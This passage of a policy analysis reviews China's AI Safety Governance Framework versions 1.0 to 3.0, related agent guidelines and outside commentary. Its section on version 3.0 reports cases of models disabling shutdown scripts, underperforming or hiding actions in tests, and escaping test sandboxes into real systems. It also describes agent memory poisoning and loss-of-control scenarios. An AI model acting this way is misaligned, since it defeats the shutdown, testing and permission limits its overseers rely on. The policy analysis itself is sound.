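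The testing that measure 5.1 called for is also incomplete. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a state research institute described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing of training data for poisoning, of open-source components for backdoors, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's account deserves more weight because he was admitting gaps in his own agency's field.

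### Agents and the Cybersecurity Law

Version 1.0 does not mention AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. The CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

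That last point resembles TC260's 2024 advice to hospitals and other users in key sectors, but human control was already a principle of the 2023 initiative. The spread of agents is a more likely reason for the guidelines than anything in version 1.0. Guidelines rank below regulations in China, but firmer requirements may follow. 每日新闻摘录 reported that TC260's working group was preparing a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications.

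China has also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives companies no specific duties. Its wording is too general to trace to the framework, and the Party had already promised oversight of AI safety at its plenum in July 2024. The same amendments raised penalties for mishandling data and for prohibited content, which can affect AI companies more directly than the new article.

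### What has no clear successor

No later rule is known to have adopted the framework's proposal to register AI systems that pass a set threshold. Chinese companies still register generative AI because they offer it to the public, and the draft grading standard sorts applications by risk instead of setting a threshold for a model's computing power. A laboratory could therefore train a highly capable model for its own use without reaching any known registration threshold. This is a serious gap, because the framework's scenario of AI copying itself and gathering resources could begin inside a laboratory. A general AI law might fill the gap. China dropped such a law from its 2025 legislative agenda, but The Straits Times reported that a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research on broader AI legislation was speeding up.

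The record on incident sharing is mixed. CAC rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. They would cover an attack on the hospital's diagnostic system, but probably not a model that misread scans without being attacked. The rules did not originate in the framework, since the CAC published a draft in December 2023, before the framework came out. In September 2026, a representative of a cybersecurity trade body told CCTV News that industry groups could pass incident notices to customers and security firms. He described this as something they could contribute, not as an existing national system.

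The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular governance dialogue in August 2025, but neither has the coordinating role that TC260 wanted a UN institution to have. The "AI safety governance alliance" has a more plausible successor in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names the organization as a platform for international cooperation, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that it would represent China and its allies internationally. It serves much the same purpose as the alliance, but there is no evidence that Chinese diplomats got the idea from TC260.

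## How did versions 2.0 and 3.0 change it, and what do outside analysts make of it?

TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024, during China Cybersecurity Week. The design has stayed the same. The biggest change is in how the framework treats AI that escapes human control. Version 1.0 covered this risk in a single sentence. The risk has its own governance principle in version 3.0, and some form of it appears in all three classes of risk.

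### Framework 2.0

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to Jiang, the drafters wrote in the preface that AI progress had been "beyond expectation". They cited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and efficient small models that anyone can download, which had made AI much easier to deploy.

TC260 added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It also changed the scenario of AI escaping control, which now begins with a sudden "leap" in intelligence. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 puts human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI and asks that people keep the final decision at critical stages. The countermeasures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are more direct than the emergency controls in version 1.0, but they would still do little against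 a system that had copied itself elsewhere or disabled them.

The scenario now belongs to a new class, derivative risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society. Version 1.0 had only a vague line on employment, but TC260 now predicts a marked fall in demand for traditional labour as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy. It also warns that disorderly construction of computing centres uses up electricity, land and water, that students and researchers may lose the ability to work independently, and that people may become emotionally dependent on humanlike products.

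SESEC lists the five risk levels in version 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is. A model that controls trains nationwide could therefore rank above a much more intelligent one that drafts letters in a single office. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", but TC260 meant it as a starting point for regulators in each sector to adapt.

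The entry on weapons is also fuller. TC260 explains that models learn from very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It adds that some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while answering. Extremists could use either route to get help. Sheehan and Singer name excluding weapons data from training as one of the remedies. Version 1.0 contained the same measure but did not list it as a remedy for weapons misuse, so this is an improvement. However, excluding data from training does not address documents that a model looks up later, which is the route TC260 had just added.

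Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warns that flaws in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". Its countermeasure is to assess more carefully how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer found this "unsatisfying", and the countermeasure does not address criminal use.

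TC260 also reorganized the guidelines by stage of a system's life (research, deployment, operation and use), instead of giving each group its own list. SESEC expects this to leave fewer gaps. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, overstates the change when it says that a "declaration" has become an "operational manual". It counts over 30 measures in the new guidelines, but version 1.0 already had 35. Version 1.0 also had several of the items that the newsletter presents as advances, such as returning to an earlier version of a model, channels for complaints, and cooperation through the G20 and BRICS.

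### Framework 3.0

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and most of the new material follows from that change.

The framework now has a separate group of risks for AI agents. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. An attacker could steal the agent's login, exploit permissions it never needed, or replace its goal. The agent could also misunderstand its instructions or get false data from a payment tool. If an attacker planted a false supplier record in the agent's memory, the agent might rely on it for months. TC260 covers each of these risks. The contents list also shows a nine-page appendix on managing agent risks, by far the longest of the three.

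Robots and other AI systems with bodies also have their own group of risks, which includes jammed sensors, injuries caused by a model's mistaken decisions, emotional dependence on care robots, and faults that spread from one machine to a whole warehouse fleet. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the CCTV interview, Wen Yuheng called the separate treatment of agents and robots a "structural shift". He said people used to move real-world activity onto computers, but now agents' actions on computers affect the real world. The shift is less abrupt than he suggests, since version 1.0 had already covered failures in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

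The most striking addition is an entry on models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. TC260 says a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry describes cases that the industry has reported:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
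- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

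In its account of loss of control, version 1.0 described AI acquiring outside resources as a future possibility that could not be ruled out, whereas this entry treats it as a fault that a current model may have. TC260 places the entry among the inherent risks, where it fits better than under ethics, but still classes the more distant scenario of AI escaping human control as a derivative risk.

In the preface, TC260 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It says this "self-accelerating" trend has already appeared. It does not say whether the technology will outpace people's ability to predict and control it, but says the question calls for attention and vigilance.

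Version 3.0 treats open models more even-handedly than version 2.0 did. TC260 notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. But it also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. According to the CCTV interviewer in 央视新闻, version 3.0 lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models.

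The contents list also shows a new section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes. CCTV News reported that version 3.0 puts more weight on matching safety measures to the level of risk, and that companies should build safety into every stage of a product's life, including retirement.

### Diplomacy or a plan for Chinese standards?

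According to Sheehan and Singer, if TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, the framework is best read as part of China's AI diplomacy. If it writes mainly for Chinese officials and companies, the text is more likely to reflect what they really think about the risks and to foreshadow new rules.

Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mainly domestic. They cited the standards that had followed version 1.0 and the choice of venue. TC260 released the text at a Chinese awareness week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and China used the UN meetings to launch a different AI initiative. They acknowledged evidence to the contrary, including the English translation, the calls for international cooperation and the stated aim of building consensus among governments. They concluded that China was offering other countries an example rather than preparing a specific agreement.

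The columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, took the opposite view of version 3.0. She noted that it was also published in English and called it "clearly aimed for Western audiences". But all three versions have had an official English text, so the translation is no sign that TC260 has turned towards the West. A committee could also easily translate a document that it wrote for Chinese companies.

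A commentary on version 2.0 by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, better supports the outward-looking view. In a passage Jiang quotes, Hong said China was aligning itself with international norms and showing its openness to cooperation. He gave the example of labelling AI-generated content, where he saw similar approaches in the United States and the European Union. Li Yangchun, whose research academy helped to draft version 3.0, told CCTV that China's approach offered a practical reference for global governance. He also stressed help for developing countries, so TC260's intended foreign readers may not be mainly Western.

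The standards support the domestic reading less than Sheehan and Singer suggest, because work on many of them began before version 1.0 came out. The draft standard on risk grading, which grew out of version 2.0, is better evidence.

Version 3.0 is further evidence that the framework is written for a domestic audience. TC260 again chose cybersecurity week for the release, although Xi Jinping had opened a large international AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The stated aim is also narrower. TC260 sought a worldwide consensus in version 1.0, but the preface to version 3.0 mentions only a "practical consensus" on managing AI risks and does not say among whom. The nine pages on managing AI agents are also more useful to a company's engineers than to a diplomat.

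On balance, Sheehan and Singer are right about version 2.0, and their case is at least as strong for version 3.0. It is weaker for version 1.0, which had an explicitly international aim and no record of leading to standards. But even a text written for a domestic audience may not reflect official priorities, because a committee may write what it expects its superiors to welcome.

### Does the language on catastrophic risk guide policy?

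Most analysts agree that TC260 now discusses catastrophic risks seriously. They disagree about how much this affects what the government does.

The Reuters report in The Straits Times, which compares versions 1.0 and 2.0, found that the Chinese authorities regard AI escaping control as "serious enough to plan for". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, went further in a commentary on the CAC's website. He said version 2.0's main objective had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". Hong likewise wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, although version 1.0 had already included AI-assisted weapons and uncontrollable AI. Official commentaries like these show which changes the CAC wants people to notice, but their authors have little reason to point out what is missing.

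MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) goes further. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, includes version 3.0 among statements it takes as signs of China's willingness to coordinate. It quotes the passage on recursive self-improvement and cites the cases of models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities. These passages show concern about the risks, but they don't show that China wants a treaty on them. The principles in version 3.0 would have been stronger evidence. There TC260 calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks and for a global governance framework "at an early date", though neither call commits China to anything.

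Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* was more reserved about version 1.0. It credited TC260 with "substantial treatment" of risks from the most advanced AI, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks", and the framework's own table of risks and remedies supports this. It considered the proposals for explainability research, incident sharing and international standards more promising.

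Geopolitechs was the most sceptical about policy as a whole. Writing about version 2.0, it said that Chinese academics were still debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have limited influence on policymakers. It also said that the CAC was in no hurry to write new binding rules and was using TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence. On this account, a new version of the framework can substitute for regulation as well as be a first step towards it.

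The history of China's binding rules supports the sceptics. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview about the period before version 1.0, Matt Sheehan said that AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 was about managing public opinion. He saw a real change after that, as leaders began to treat AI as a matter of national power and to use *anquan* for catastrophic risks. But he had also heard from entrepreneurs in Shanghai that the CAC was still constantly testing their models and changing its view of unacceptable content from week to week. No binding Chinese rule is known to require comparable tests for self-replication or help with weapons.

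Sheehan also said that deepfakes fell outside the new, narrower idea of "AI safety" in policy documents. The framework uses *anquan* much more broadly, so the word alone does not show which risks a later policy covers.

Economic growth is the other competing priority. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice", though they thought the technical detail in version 2.0 might give substance to what had been mostly symbolic language. Version 3.0 keeps that order. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority", but also promises prompt action against threats to human survival. Thorbecke reported that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

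Wen Yuheng said safeguards should become stricter when developers discover a higher risk and looser when the risk is lower, instead of following a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is reasonable in principle, but it depends on someone finding the risk in time, and a CAC official admitted the same week that China lacked regular professional testing of models' safeguards.

The framework's language also appears to be starting to have practical effects. Concordia AI noted that TC260's January 2025 draft list of future standards included some on loss of control and on misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The agent guidelines followed in May 2026, and a mandatory standard on agents is in preparation. The framework's provisions on control are most likely to become binding through rules on agents. An agent that exceeds its permissions is already a danger to ordinary customers, so regulators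 can act without first deciding whether AI might one day threaten humanity.

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Version 3.0's principle on loss of control repeats that list in the same order, so this part of the text follows the leadership's policy. TC260 may also have influenced the speech, since it had adopted a principle on preventing loss of control ten months earlier.

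In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that the article did not call for slowing AI development.
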